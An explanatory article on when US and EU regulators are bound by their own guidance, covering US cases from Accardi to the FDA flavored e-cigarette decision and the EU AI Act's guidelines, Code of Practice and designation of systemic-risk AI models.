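# Regulators bound by their own published guidance and codes of practice

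## What does it mean for a regulator to be bound by its own guidance?

Regulators issue guidance, such as guidelines, policy statements and answers to frequent questions, to explain how they interpret the law and plan to use their powers. Guidance is not itself law, and it usually carries a disclaimer that it is not legally binding, yet courts in the United States and the European Union have held regulators to it, on different grounds and to different degrees. This can matter a lot when a regulator can designate a firm or product, meaning place it by name in a category that carries extra legal duties.

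The American insurer MetLife brought one such case. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress let the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designate financial companies other than banks for stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. In April 2012 FSOC published guidance saying it would consider both how vulnerable a company was to financial distress and how much damage that distress would do to the wider economy. In December 2014 it voted 9–1 to designate MetLife, this time treating all its criteria as concerning the damage rather than vulnerability. MetLife sued. At the hearing, FSOC's lawyer insisted that the Council had not changed its position. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer found that it plainly had, and she rescinded the designation.

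She held that FSOC, having announced its interpretations, had a choice "either to maintain them or to explain its deviation from them", and that it had done neither. FSOC did not have to assess vulnerability forever, so the guidance bound it, but less strictly than a statute would have. Working out how much less strictly requires first looking at where guidance stands among the other texts that a regulator works with.

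### The ladder of instruments

Legislation ranks highest. Congress gave FSOC its power in section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The European counterpart here is the EU's AI Act, a regulation of the European Parliament and the Council (where the governments of the Member States sit). A regulator can propose changes to legislation but cannot make them. To amend parts of the AI Act in 2026, Parliament and the Council had to adopt a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July.

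The next step down is a rule that the regulator makes with the force of law, under power granted by the legislature. In the United States these are called legislative rules, and an agency normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments before adopting one. The US Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) lists public participation in rule making among the basic purposes of the statute that governs federal agencies. The procedure is slow. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) gave its first notice of a rule on designations in October 2010, published two rounds of proposals during 2011 and finished in April 2012. An agency normally has to repeat notice and comment to amend such a rule.

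The nearest EU equivalent is the delegated act. Van Dam (2020) explains in *Guidance documents of the European Commission in the Dutch legal order* that legislation can empower the European Commission, the EU's executive, to supplement or amend that legislation's "non-essential elements". Parliament and Council set the conditions, and they can keep a right to object to a delegated act or to revoke the power. The AI Act, for example, attaches legal consequences to a figure for training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. The figure is 10^25 floating-point operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend it when technical progress makes this necessary, and must do so by delegated act rather than in guidelines or a press release.

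The next instrument is guidance, which the regulator writes alone. The main example for AI is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. (A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as the large language models behind chatbots do.) The Commission consulted the public for a month beforehand, but van Dam points out that the EU Treaties lay down no procedure for issuing guidance. Most of the constraints come from the Commission's internal rules, which since 2017 have required the commissioners as a body to approve important interpretative guidance after consultation among departments. This process is much less demanding than the one for a delegated act, and no other institution has a veto.

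FSOC printed its guidance as an appendix to its legislative rule and put it through the same notice and comment, so the guidance had a more formal origin than most. Collyer mentioned the publication for comment when she faulted FSOC for departing from the guidance. Her judgment should therefore be applied with a little caution to guidance that an agency simply posts on its website.

The Commission also cannot use guidance to impose obligations that the legislation doesn't already contain. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, will annul a supposed guideline that does so, but it reviews only acts that their author intended to have binding legal effects. In 2017 one of its advocates general, Michal Bobek, proposed a wider test of whether one could reasonably expect the act to induce compliance. As van Dam recounts, the Court declined to follow him in its 2018 judgment in *Belgium v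 Commission*. A company that dislikes ordinary guidance will therefore usually have to wait until the Commission takes a decision against it before it can challenge the guidance, and by then it may well be relying on that guidance in its defence.

Codes of practice rank lowest in the hierarchy of rules, or perhaps fall outside it. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, with comments from AI companies, civil society and others, and each company chooses whether to sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signing is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, and a company that declines can show compliance by other adequate means. No legislature has to vote on revisions to the Code, but companies must be willing to adopt them.

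Until recently, the Commission could have raised the Code's legal status. The AI Act originally allowed it to approve a code and give that code "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the supervision of committees of the Member States. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended paragraph, which no longer includes that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment.

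### Rules and individual designations

A designation falls outside this hierarchy because it settles the position of one company or one model on its own facts, whereas a rule covers everyone who fits its terms, including companies not yet founded.

US law reflects this difference in two separate kinds of procedure, rule making and adjudication. Anyone could comment on FSOC's rule. For MetLife's designation, FSOC's staff met the company's representatives twelve times, and the company handed over more than 21,000 pages. FSOC also held a hearing and then wrote a long explanation of its decision. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* sets out Article 52(4) of the AI Act, which contains both kinds of power. The Commission may designate a particular model using criteria listed in an annex, which gives one provider new duties, or it may amend those criteria by delegated act, which changes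 the test for everybody.

Guidance on designation is general in form, like a rule, but describes how the regulator will take individual decisions. Van Dam, following the legal scholar Linda Senden, calls EU texts of this type "decisional acts" and distinguishes them from guidance that the Commission addresses to national authorities. The distinction matters because national authorities carry out most EU law, so most Commission guidance concerns their powers rather than the Commission's own. Competition and state aid are the classic exceptions. General-purpose AI is another, since the Commission supervises these models itself, through its AI Office. Its guidance on how it will treat them is therefore close to a promise about its own conduct.

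### Four senses of "bound"

People who argue about whether guidance is binding often mean different things by the word.

A text may bind because it is law. It then binds companies and courts as well as the regulator, and even a good explanation from the regulator does not excuse a breach. Guidance does not bind in this sense, as the standard disclaimer states.

A regulator may also have to follow its own text for as long as the text is in force, even though it could amend it. Under the Accardi doctrine, US agencies are bound in this way by their own legislative rules. Even if an agency has a sound reason to depart from a rule, it must first change the rule by the proper procedure.

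The duty is usually looser for guidance. The regulator may depart from what it published, but it must give reasons, which FSOC failed to do. Collyer, quoting the Supreme Court, required an agency to be aware that it is changing position and to show good reasons for the new one. The agency must justify the change in more detail where there has been serious reliance on the old position. EU courts reach a comparable result through the principle of self-limitation, under which an institution that publishes rules of practice may not depart from them without reasons compatible with equal treatment.

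Finally, a regulator may follow its guidance as a matter of practice. The Commission announced in its FAQ that during the first year of the new duties, from August 2025, the AI Office would treat companies that had signed the Code but not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith. Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that supervision during that period was very cooperative. His firm represents AI providers before the authorities, so he was well placed to see this, though he is one observer with one set of clients. Such consistent practice is very useful to a company planning a product launch, but it does not by itself give the company a claim it can take to court.

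Most disputes over guidance concern the duty to give reasons. In *MetLife*, the dispute over the guidance was about whether FSOC had changed its position and, if so, whether it had explained the change. Describing guidance as "not legally binding" does not settle such a question, because the phrase means only that the text is not law. For example, the Commission's FAQ describes its AI guidelines as not legally binding, but also as the interpretation "on which it will base its enforcement action". The Commission's 2017 internal rules require the commissioners to approve interpretative guidance because, under the Court's case law, such guidance may "legally bind the Commission".

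The obligation falls mainly on the regulator. A company can hold the regulator to its published reading of the law and still argue, in another case, that the reading is wrong. The Commission accepts in the same FAQ that only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

### What a court does with an unlawful decision

A court that finds fault with a regulator's decision does not normally replace it with its own. In the EU, the court annuls the decision, which removes it as if the regulator had never adopted it, and the regulator must then do whatever the judgment requires. A US court usually sets the decision aside and remands it, or sends it back to the agency to reconsider. Sometimes it remands the decision but leaves it in force while the agency fixes it. When a company challenges its designation by FSOC, the Dodd-Frank Act allows the court only to dismiss the action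 or order FSOC to rescind the designation.

In all these variants the court judges the decision the regulator actually made, on the reasons it gave. Collyer described her review as narrow and noted that a court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's. So if a court rejects a decision because the reasons were poor, the regulator may still reach the same result or a different one. The standard American example is the *Chenery* litigation of the 1940s. In 1943 the Supreme Court sent a decision back to the Securities and Exchange Commission because the Commission's reasons did not justify it. The Commission reached the same result for different reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

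FSOC could in principle have done something similar. It could have started again, said openly that it no longer regarded vulnerability as part of the test, and defended that view. It would also have had to weigh the costs of designation to MetLife, which Collyer had faulted it for refusing to do, and either show how the company's distress would cause severe damage or justify dropping that standard too. A second attempt therefore takes more than redrafting, and sometimes a regulator can find no good reasons for its decision. Better reasons also don't help if the regulator never had the power to make the decision.

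A company that wins only because the regulator gave inadequate reasons still gains time. Fifteen months passed between FSOC's vote and the judgment, and FSOC would have needed a new procedure to make a new designation. A developer may replace an AI model within a year, so a delay of that length could outlast the model.

### Why the question is live

The provisions on classifying AI models as presenting systemic risk, including the Commission's power to designate them, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*. For the first year, the Commission could designate a model but could not fine its provider for neglecting the resulting duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever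 is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties.

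## When must a US agency follow rules it has set for itself?

The Accardi doctrine is named after Joseph Accardi, an Italian who entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without a visa. The government began deportation proceedings against him in 1947. He accepted that it could deport him but applied to have his deportation suspended. By statute, the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, could grant this to a person of good moral character if, for example, deportation would seriously harm the finances of a spouse or child living lawfully in the country.

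The Attorney General had delegated these decisions by regulation. Lower officials considered applications, and the Board of Immigration Appeals heard appeals. The Attorney General appointed the Board's members and could remove them at will, but the regulation required the Board to exercise the discretion that the statute gave him. In October 1952, while Accardi's case was still open, the Attorney General announced that he planned to deport certain "unsavory characters". According to Accardi, the Attorney General also drew up a confidential list of one hundred such people, including Accardi, and circulated it to the Board. The Board rejected Accardi's appeal six months after the announcement.

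In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that Accardi should have the chance to prove his claim that the Attorney General had prejudged his case by circulating a list of people to be deported. If he succeeded, the Board of Immigration Appeals would have to hear him again without the list. The majority reasoned that the regulation governing the Board had the force of law and gave it discretion as broad as the Attorney General's. They said that having discretion meant deciding according to one's own understanding and conscience, so an official who dictated the Board's decision would break the regulation. The Attorney General therefore could not do so "as long as the regulations remain operative".

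He could lawfully have got the outcome he wanted by calling up the case and deciding it himself, as the same regulations allowed, or by amending the regulations. But he could not formally leave the decision to the Board and then dictate it.

Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the four dissenters, compared suspending a deportation to granting a pardon. He reasoned that Congress had entrusted the decision to the Attorney General alone and that the Board was merely part of his staff, so it made no legal difference if he pressured its members. The majority could agree that no statute required the Attorney General to set up an independent Board, but it held him to the regulation because he had made it and had not repealed it.

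Accardi got his hearing but lost. In *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the trial judge's finding that the Board had decided freely. Witnesses had testified that there was no list as such, and only one Board member definitely knew that the deportation program covered Accardi. The doctrine had entitled him only to have the Board make its own decision, even if it went against him.

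### Procedures the agency did not have to offer

William Vitarelli worked for the Interior Department as an education specialist in Palau, in the Pacific, and the Secretary of the Interior could have dismissed him without giving a reason. In 1954 the Department instead accused him of being a security risk, citing alleged sympathies with communists during the 1940s and periodicals he had bought. The Department had a standing order on how to conduct such cases. At the hearing it produced no evidence and called no witnesses, while the security officer and board members asked him about racial equality, his votes for the socialist Norman Thomas and whether he was religious.

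The U.S. Supreme Court's *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959) identifies three breaches of the order. The written charges omitted much of what the questioners asked about, the board admitted irrelevant material, and Vitarelli had no chance to cross-examine an informant whom the security officer had named. All nine justices agreed that the dismissal was invalid. The Secretary had not needed to give a reason, but once he cited national security, he had to follow the procedure for national security cases. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote, "He that takes the procedural sword shall perish with that sword." The Court ordered Vitarelli's reinstatement but left the Secretary free to dismiss him later by lawful means.

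An agency therefore can't defend breaking its own rule by pointing out that no statute or constitutional provision required the safeguard. Otherwise the doctrine would add very little, since agencies must already provide the safeguards that statutes and the Constitution require.

### Rules for the agency's own convenience

Some procedural rules do not exist to protect anyone. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which licensed trucking companies, could grant temporary permits without a hearing to meet an urgent need that existing carriers could not. Its rules required a supporting statement from the customer with at least 11 items of information, including the names of carriers that had failed or refused to provide the service. American Farm Lines, a federation of farm cooperatives, applied for a permit to haul freight for the Department of Defense. The Department's statement left out the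 full list of carriers and the dates it had approached them, but the Commission granted the permit.

Rival carriers challenged it and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970). The majority thought the Commission had made these rules mainly to collect the information it needed. An agency may relax rules of that kind, and a court will intervene only if the complaining party shows substantial prejudice, meaning real damage to its ability to make its case. The rivals had filed objections that fill some 156 pages of the printed record, so they could hardly show such prejudice. The majority distinguished *Vitarelli*, where the rules gave individuals important procedural benefits, and *Accardi*, where a body that had to use its own discretion had allegedly failed to do so.

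Justice William Brennan and two colleagues dissented, which shows that judges can disagree about how to classify a rule. Congress had restricted new permits partly to protect existing carriers. The missing items bore on the central issue in the case, whether those carriers could do the work, and without those items the carriers could not answer specific complaints. In Brennan's view, the rules did far more than organize the agency's work. Claimants can nearly always describe a rule as a protection, and agencies as an aid to their own work, so the rule's stated purpose and history become important evidence.

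### A breach that changed nothing

A taxpayer named Caceres offered a bribe to an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agent during an audit. The agent wore a concealed transmitter to two later meetings. The IRS manual required Justice Department approval for such recordings, but senior IRS officials could approve them in an emergency with less than 48 hours to spare. They did so both times. The lower courts held that the IRS had created the emergencies through its own scheduling and excluded the recordings from Caceres's criminal trial.

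In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that recordings the IRS had made without the Justice Department approval required by its own rules could be used as evidence. Neither the Constitution nor any statute required that approval. Caceres had not relied on the rule, since he didn't know he was being recorded, and the Justice Department would certainly have approved if the IRS had asked sooner. The majority also feared that automatically excluding evidence when agencies broke their own rules would lead them to write fewer and less protective ones.

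Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that hardly anyone plans their conduct around an agency's investigative rules, so if those rules were binding only when people relied on them, an agency could ignore them with impunity as long as it did so consistently. He also noted that the IRS had adopted the rules in this case after a Senate inquiry in the 1960s exposed widespread unauthorized eavesdropping, which makes it hard to call them mere office routine.

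*Caceres* matters less to a company fighting a regulatory decision than it may appear to, because Caceres sought a much more drastic remedy. He wanted to keep reliable evidence of a crime out of a trial, whereas a company contesting its designation asks the court for the ordinary remedy of setting aside the agency's decision. The majority observed that breaking a regulation may well violate the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which also governs court review of agency decisions.

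### Internal manuals

The Supreme Court's decisions on manuals are difficult to reconcile. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Bureau of Indian Affairs had refused assistance to a man who lost his income when a strike shut the mine where he worked. The Bureau's manual limited the assistance to people living on reservations, and he had moved from his to a nearby community. But the manual also required the Bureau to publish eligibility conditions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and it had not published this one. The Court held that the Bureau had to follow its own internal procedures before it could deny assistance to people who otherwise qualified. It also said more broadly that agencies must follow their own procedures where the rights of individuals are affected.

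In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the Social Security Administration's claims manual did not bind the agency. An official had wrongly told a woman that she was not eligible for a benefit, and had not followed the manual's instruction to recommend a written application. She applied about a year later and sued for the payments she had missed. The Court ruled against her, describing the manual as an internal handbook with no legal force.

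The outcomes are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. Hansen wanted benefits for a period when she had not filed the application the law required, and an official's breach of a manual could not remove that requirement. In Ruiz, the agency was using an unpublished condition to exclude people who might otherwise qualify. This distinction leaves open what a court should do when an agency ignores its manual and no statute bars the claim.

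Appeals courts have disagreed about whether the Social Security Administration must follow HALLEX, its manual for hearings and appeals, according to Watson's *Disability Claims, Guidance Documents, and the Problem of Nonlegislative Rules* (2013). The Fifth Circuit, relying on *Ruiz*, reverses a decision if a breach of HALLEX prejudiced the claimant. The Ninth Circuit does not reverse for a breach alone, even a prejudicial one. Watson would ask whether a text reasonably invites outsiders to rely on it, and thinks HALLEX does not, because the agency presents it as operating instructions for employees. The agency posts HALLEX on its website, so on this view publication alone does not make staff instructions a commitment to the public.

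In *United States v. Herbert L. Horne* (1983), the First Circuit held that a tax assessment that complied with the statutes and regulations was valid whether or not it also complied with the IRS manual.

### Three questions, in order

The Supreme Court has not combined these cases into a single test, but they suggest an order in which to approach a claim.

A court can start by asking whether the text has the force of law and, if not, whether the agency meant to bind itself. A legislative rule usually meets this test, although its wording still matters. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) describes a 1996 case in which the federal workplace safety agency had missed its own codified deadline for finishing a rule on indoor smoking. The D.C. Circuit declined to enforce the deadline because it read the date as a goal. With guidance, the court has to look at the wording and context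 for signs that the agency meant to bind itself. An agency can also remove the doubt by regulation. Social Security has declared its published rulings binding on every part of the agency, and Watson cites a 1981 case in which the Fifth Circuit reversed because one of these rulings had been disregarded.

If the text binds the agency, it matters whom the text protects. A right to cross-examine an informant protects the person accused. In *American Farm Lines*, the justices disagreed about whether a requirement to list other trucking companies protected those companies or just informed the agency.

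The amount of prejudice a claimant must show depends on the kind of rule, so prejudice is considered last. For a rule that mainly serves the agency, a claimant must show substantial prejudice under *American Farm Lines*. Whether a claimant must show prejudice for a protective rule is less settled. The Court in *Vitarelli* did not ask whether a proper hearing would have ended differently, and Marshall's dissent in *Caceres* cites other cases in which the Court enforced a rule without any sign that compliance would have changed the result. But the Fifth Circuit requires prejudice when it enforces HALLEX, so a careful claimant will try to prove it even for a protective rule.

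### A grant program that ran on a manual

The D.C. Circuit's *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration* (1985) is a good test of these questions because it involved no legislative rule. Two federal agencies, the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration (LEAA) and the volunteering agency ACTION, created a joint program to fund local crime prevention. They signed a memorandum of agreement, announced the program in the Federal Register and referred applicants to a guideline manual for the details. Massachusetts Fair Share applied for money to prevent arson in Boston. It ranked fifteenth of thirty semifinalists, and the heads of the two agencies then jointly chose it as one of eleven finalists, subject to settling some minor issues.

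LEAA went on investigating by itself. Nearly three months later, its head wrote a letter rejecting the application on six grounds. ACTION's director refused to sign the letter, but LEAA sent it anyway. A hearing officer found the rejection void, but a Justice Department administrator upheld it because there were facts to support each ground.

The D.C. Circuit reversed without considering whether the grounds were sound. On the question of commitment, every basic document described joint decisions, and the manual stated that the two agency heads "will approve or disapprove" applications. Nothing suggested that either could act alone. The procedure also protected outsiders, at least in effect, since an applicant that had won over both agencies could not lose its award because one of them changed its mind. The court did not discuss prejudice, but it would have been easy to find because Fair Share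 had lost a conditional grant through the unilateral letter. As in *Accardi*, the claimant won only a proper decision. The court sent the case back, and the two agencies could presumably still have refused the grant together.

The opinion covers much more than formal regulations. It cites earlier appeals court decisions that enforced or relied on a personnel manual, a weekly bulletin, an agency's "usual practice" and even instructions that the IRS had reported in a news release. But the precedent is somewhat one-sided. LEAA did not argue that the documents allowed it to act alone, and at the hearing it dropped its claim to a separate statutory power to cancel the award. The opinion also does not mention *Hansen*, which the Supreme Court had decided four years earlier and which would have been the obvious authority for LEAA to cite.

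### Where the duty comes from

Courts have enforced the doctrine for decades without agreeing on its legal basis. In 1954 the Supreme Court referred to the "due process required by the regulations", which sounds constitutional. Five years later Justice Frankfurter called the doctrine a "judicially evolved rule of administrative law". According to Mastrodimos, the Court did not suggest the APA was relevant until *Caceres*, and lower courts have since relied on due process, the APA or a free-standing right to sue.

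The legal scholar Thomas Merrill, whose account Mastrodimos adopts, argues that an agency must follow its own regulations because of their legal force. Congress delegates to agencies the power to make rules that work like statutes, and statutes bind the officials who apply them as well as the public. Merrill concedes that no written provision states this, but he regards it as a background assumption of the legal system.

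The choice affects who can sue. Due process protects individuals, so it suits a person facing deportation or dismissal but not the environmental group that sued the Environmental Protection Agency over a missed deadline for a rule on toxic vehicle emissions. Yet a federal district court held in that case in 2005 that the agency's regulation imposed a mandatory duty, a result that Merrill's theory explains much better than due process does. The choice also affects where a claimant can raise a breach. A defendant could rely on a constitutional right in a criminal trial, as Marshall wanted, whereas the APA is mainly a means of challenging agency action and does not permit review of decisions that the law leaves entirely to the agency.

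The source of the duty matters more for guidance. If the duty comes from the legal force of regulations, a text without that force cannot create it, and the result in *Hansen* follows. The D.C. Circuit in *Massachusetts Fair Share* instead traced the doctrine to fair play and the dislike of unjust discrimination. Those concerns apply to a manual as much as to a regulation if the agency has led people to expect that it will follow the manual.

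### When published guidance is enough

Guidance supports an Accardi claim most securely when a regulation makes it binding, as with Social Security's rulings. Without such a regulation, the claimant needs something close to the LEAA manual: firm wording addressed to outsiders, a specific procedural step that the agency skipped, and preferably a loss that followed from skipping it. The choice of court matters too, since the claim is more promising in the D.C. or Fifth Circuit than in the First or Ninth. A prominent statement that the text is not binding would badly weaken it, because the claimant has to show that the agency intended the opposite. (Very firm wording carries a different risk, that a court will decide the agency should have made the text as a legislative rule.)

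Guidance on designation often doesn't bind an agency under *Accardi* because of what it covers. *Accardi*, *Vitarelli* and *Ruiz* all concerned steps that an agency had to take, and a court can tell fairly easily whether it took them. Much designation guidance instead describes how a regulator will interpret and weigh its criteria. MetLife's complaint about vulnerability concerned guidance of this kind, and FSOC could have answered it by admitting the change and giving good reasons. If the same kind of document promised to notify a company and let it reply before designation, the company would have a much stronger *Accardi* claim, because good reasons for the designation would not excuse the agency for skipping the reply.

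## When may a US agency depart from its earlier guidance?

An agency's duty to explain a change of position comes from the APA, which requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. From that requirement the Supreme Court has developed what courts call the change-in-position doctrine, or inconsistency review. A court asks whether the agency had an earlier position and changed it. If so, the court asks whether the agency showed that it knew it was changing position, gave good reasons and took account of people who had relied on the old position.

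### Changing a policy openly

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces a ban on indecent language in US broadcasting. For years it did not treat a single swear word as indecent if the speaker used it as an exclamation rather than literally. In 2004 it dropped that exception, and it later found that Fox had broken the ban when celebrities swore during two live awards shows. An appeals court ruled against the FCC, partly because the court's own precedents required an agency to explain a change of policy more fully than a new policy.

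In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four, finding no basis in the APA for reviewing every policy change more strictly. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency need not convince a court that its new reasons are better than its old ones. The new policy must be lawful, and the agency must have good reasons for it and believe it is better, which a deliberate change normally shows. But the agency must know that it is changing course, so it cannot silently ignore a policy still in force. The FCC easily met this requirement because it had openly disavowed its earlier decisions.

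Scalia wrote that an agency must justify itself more fully when its new policy rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought an agency should always have to explain why it changed its policy, as well as why the new one is good. The majority's rule makes it easier for an agency to change policy when its new leaders look at the same facts but have different priorities.

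An agency can also leave its policy in place and depart from it in one case. Yueh-Shaio Yang had entered the United States by fraud and asked the immigration service to waive his deportation. The service normally disregarded the fraud by which an applicant had entered, but it counted some of Yang's fraud against him. In *INS v. Yang* (1996), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency acts arbitrarily if it announces and follows a policy on how it will use its discretion and then departs from it irrationally, without openly changing it. Yang still lost, because the service had merely taken a narrow view of what counted as entry fraud. The service had created the exception for entry fraud itself, so it could define that exception within reason. If a company accuses an agency of ignoring its own policy, the agency may therefore reply that the policy never covered the company's case.

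### Thin reasons and ignored reliance

In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Labor Department gave too little explanation for departing from its earlier guidance. Federal law exempts car dealers from paying overtime to certain salesmen and mechanics, but it was unclear whether this covered service advisors, who sell repairs to customers. The department accepted that it did in a 1978 opinion letter and confirmed this in its enforcement handbook in 1987. In 2011 it adopted a legislative rule reversing this position, with almost no explanation. The Supreme Court held that this was inadequate given that dealers had negotiated pay for decades on the old understanding, and it told the lower court to interpret the statute without deferring to the new rule.

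The Department of Homeland Security lost a similar case over a policy it had announced only in a memorandum. The 2012 memorandum set out criteria for deferring the deportation of people who had come to the country unlawfully as children. Blake Emerson notes in *The Claims of Official Reason* (2019) that it instructed officials to consider each person individually and did not appear to require a particular result. Emerson argues that such guidance cannot command anyone, but that people still make plans around it, so an agency must consider those plans before rescinding it.

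The Supreme Court took much the same view in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The Department had rescinded the Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals program in 2017, when the program protected about 700,000 people. The government argued that nobody could legitimately rely on a memorandum that expressly conferred no rights and offered protection for only two years at a time. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that those limits affected how much weight the reliance deserved, but that the Department had to consider it before acting. The Department could still have decided that other interests mattered more.

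### What the FDA told e-cigarette makers

The Supreme Court looked most closely at guidance in a dispute over flavored e-cigarettes. Under a 2009 statute, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new tobacco product. The FDA must refuse unless the company shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". To decide this, the FDA must weigh the chance that smokers will quit against the chance that non-smokers will start. The FDA extended this requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016, when thousands of flavors were already on sale. A federal court set a deadline of September 9, 2020, for applications.

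The FDA advised companies at length before the deadline. At a public meeting in 2018, it told them on a slide that no specific studies were required. In its 2019 guidance, it acknowledged that there might be little research on such new products, and it listed alternatives to long-term studies, including reviews of the scientific literature. But it called literature reviews a "less robust form of support" and asked companies to show how any borrowed data applied to their own products. It also recommended comparisons with other tobacco products but let companies choose which ones, as long as they explained their choice.

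The FDA issued separate guidance on enforcement in April 2020. It planned to concentrate on flavored cartridges, which teenagers preferred, and predicted little effect on small businesses that mainly sold other types. But it also listed as a priority any product marketed in ways likely to attract minors, whatever the device. Throughout this period, it urged companies to submit marketing plans describing measures such as age checks and quantity limits. In a proposed rule, it called the information in these plans "critical" to its review.

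More than 500 companies submitted applications, covering over 6.5 million products. Under an internal FDA memorandum written in July 2021, an application had a "fatal flaw" if it contained neither a randomized controlled trial nor a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. The FDA issued a more flexible memorandum in August and withdrew it eight days later. It then began refusing applications, and the first wave covered about 1.2 million products.

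Two of the unsuccessful companies, Triton and Vapetasia, made liquids for refillable devices, with flavors such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". Both submitted a literature review, and Vapetasia added a survey in which 83 percent of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them stop smoking. The FDA wanted a trial, a cohort study or other robust evidence that the companies' dessert, candy and fruit flavors had benefits for adult smokers that tobacco-flavored products did not. The agency did not evaluate the companies' marketing plans, "for the sake of efficiency".

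The companies argued that they had followed the FDA's instructions and that the FDA had then applied different ones. Howe recounts in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* that the full Fifth Circuit agreed in 2024, calling this a "regulatory switcheroo". The court said the FDA had told companies they did not need any specific study, then refused them for lacking one. It had let them choose their comparisons, then faulted them for omitting a particular one. It had also prioritized cartridges, then refused liquids for refillable devices as well. The judges were especially troubled that the FDA had not read the marketing plans.

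### Why the Supreme Court saw no switch

In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously set aside the Fifth Circuit's decision. Justice Samuel Alito described the FDA as "unable or unwilling to say in clear and specific terms" what applicants had to provide, and he accepted that companies might have expected an easier standard. But he found hardly any specific commitments on scientific evidence, comparisons or device types in the guidance, and so concluded that the FDA had not abandoned an earlier position on them.

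He read the guidance on scientific evidence as allowing companies to do without a trial or cohort study if they offered other evidence that was rigorous and relevant to their products. The FDA had refused these applications because the alternative evidence was too weak. It had warned that it regarded literature reviews as less robust, and the companies' own review found too little evidence to tell whether flavors helped people stop smoking. Vapetasia's survey was not adequately tied to its flavored products.

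The "fatal flaw" memorandum was more awkward for the FDA because it came close to the strict rule that the companies said it had secretly applied. The FDA assured the Court that the memorandum had played no part in its decisions. Courts presume that officials act properly unless a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith, and the Court held that the companies had not made one. Outsiders will rarely have the evidence to prove that an agency applied an unpublished standard.

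The companies had a better argument about comparisons. Alito conceded that the FDA had never explicitly told them to compare sweet flavors with tobacco flavors, but he thought the requirement followed naturally from what it had told them, since it had stressed both comparisons between products and the appeal of sweet flavors to the young. The companies had even tried to make such comparisons in their applications, which suggested that they had understood. An agency therefore does not change its position when it adds a requirement that was not in its guidance, if applicants could have predicted it.

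On device types, the Court contrasted the FDA's enforcement guidance with the policy in *Fox*, where the FCC had given broadcasters a safe harbor for fleeting exclamations and later removed it. The FDA had only announced which products it would pursue first, and its guidance did not exempt the rest. The Court added that even if the FDA had changed its position, it had justified the change with evidence that teenagers had moved from flavored cartridges to flavored disposable devices. The FDA could reasonably infer from this that the flavor attracted them more than the device.

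The companies' reliance argument also failed. The Court held that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest, and contrasted the decades of reliance in *Encino*. The companies were among the first to receive decisions under a new regime, so they had no established practice to rely on. Any company regulated under a recent statute faces the same difficulty, even if it has spent heavily on following the agency's advice.

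This outcome depended mostly on how loosely the FDA had worded its guidance. If it had told companies that a good literature review would be enough, refusing them for lack of a trial would plainly have been a change. The FDA would have struggled to show that it was aware of that change, because it maintained that its position on evidence had never changed. Because of the caveats in its guidance, it did not have to justify any change on that point. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but took a more favorable view of the guidance. She thought the FDA had reasonably left applicants some flexibility and that the need for rigorous evidence should have surprised no one, given the statute and the known risks to young people.

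### The unread marketing plans

The FDA had been much more definite about marketing plans, and it did not ask the Supreme Court to overturn the finding that it had acted unlawfully on this point. It argued that the error was harmless because reading the plans would not have changed the result. It had later read very similar plans from other companies and refused those companies too.

The APA requires courts to consider whether an error caused prejudice. But under *Chenery*, a court normally sends a flawed decision back to the agency even if it suspects the agency will reach the same decision again. The Fifth Circuit had resolved this tension in the companies' favor by holding that an error is harmless only when the law would have required the agency to reach the same result anyway.

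The Supreme Court rejected that rule as too strict. A court need not send a decision back when the error clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the substance of the decision, such as when only one of an agency's many factual findings was unsound. But the Court suspected that the FDA's approach was too lenient, and it knew of no earlier case in which it had excused a legal error because of the agency's later decisions in other cases. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) observes that the Court left the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the point with little further guidance.

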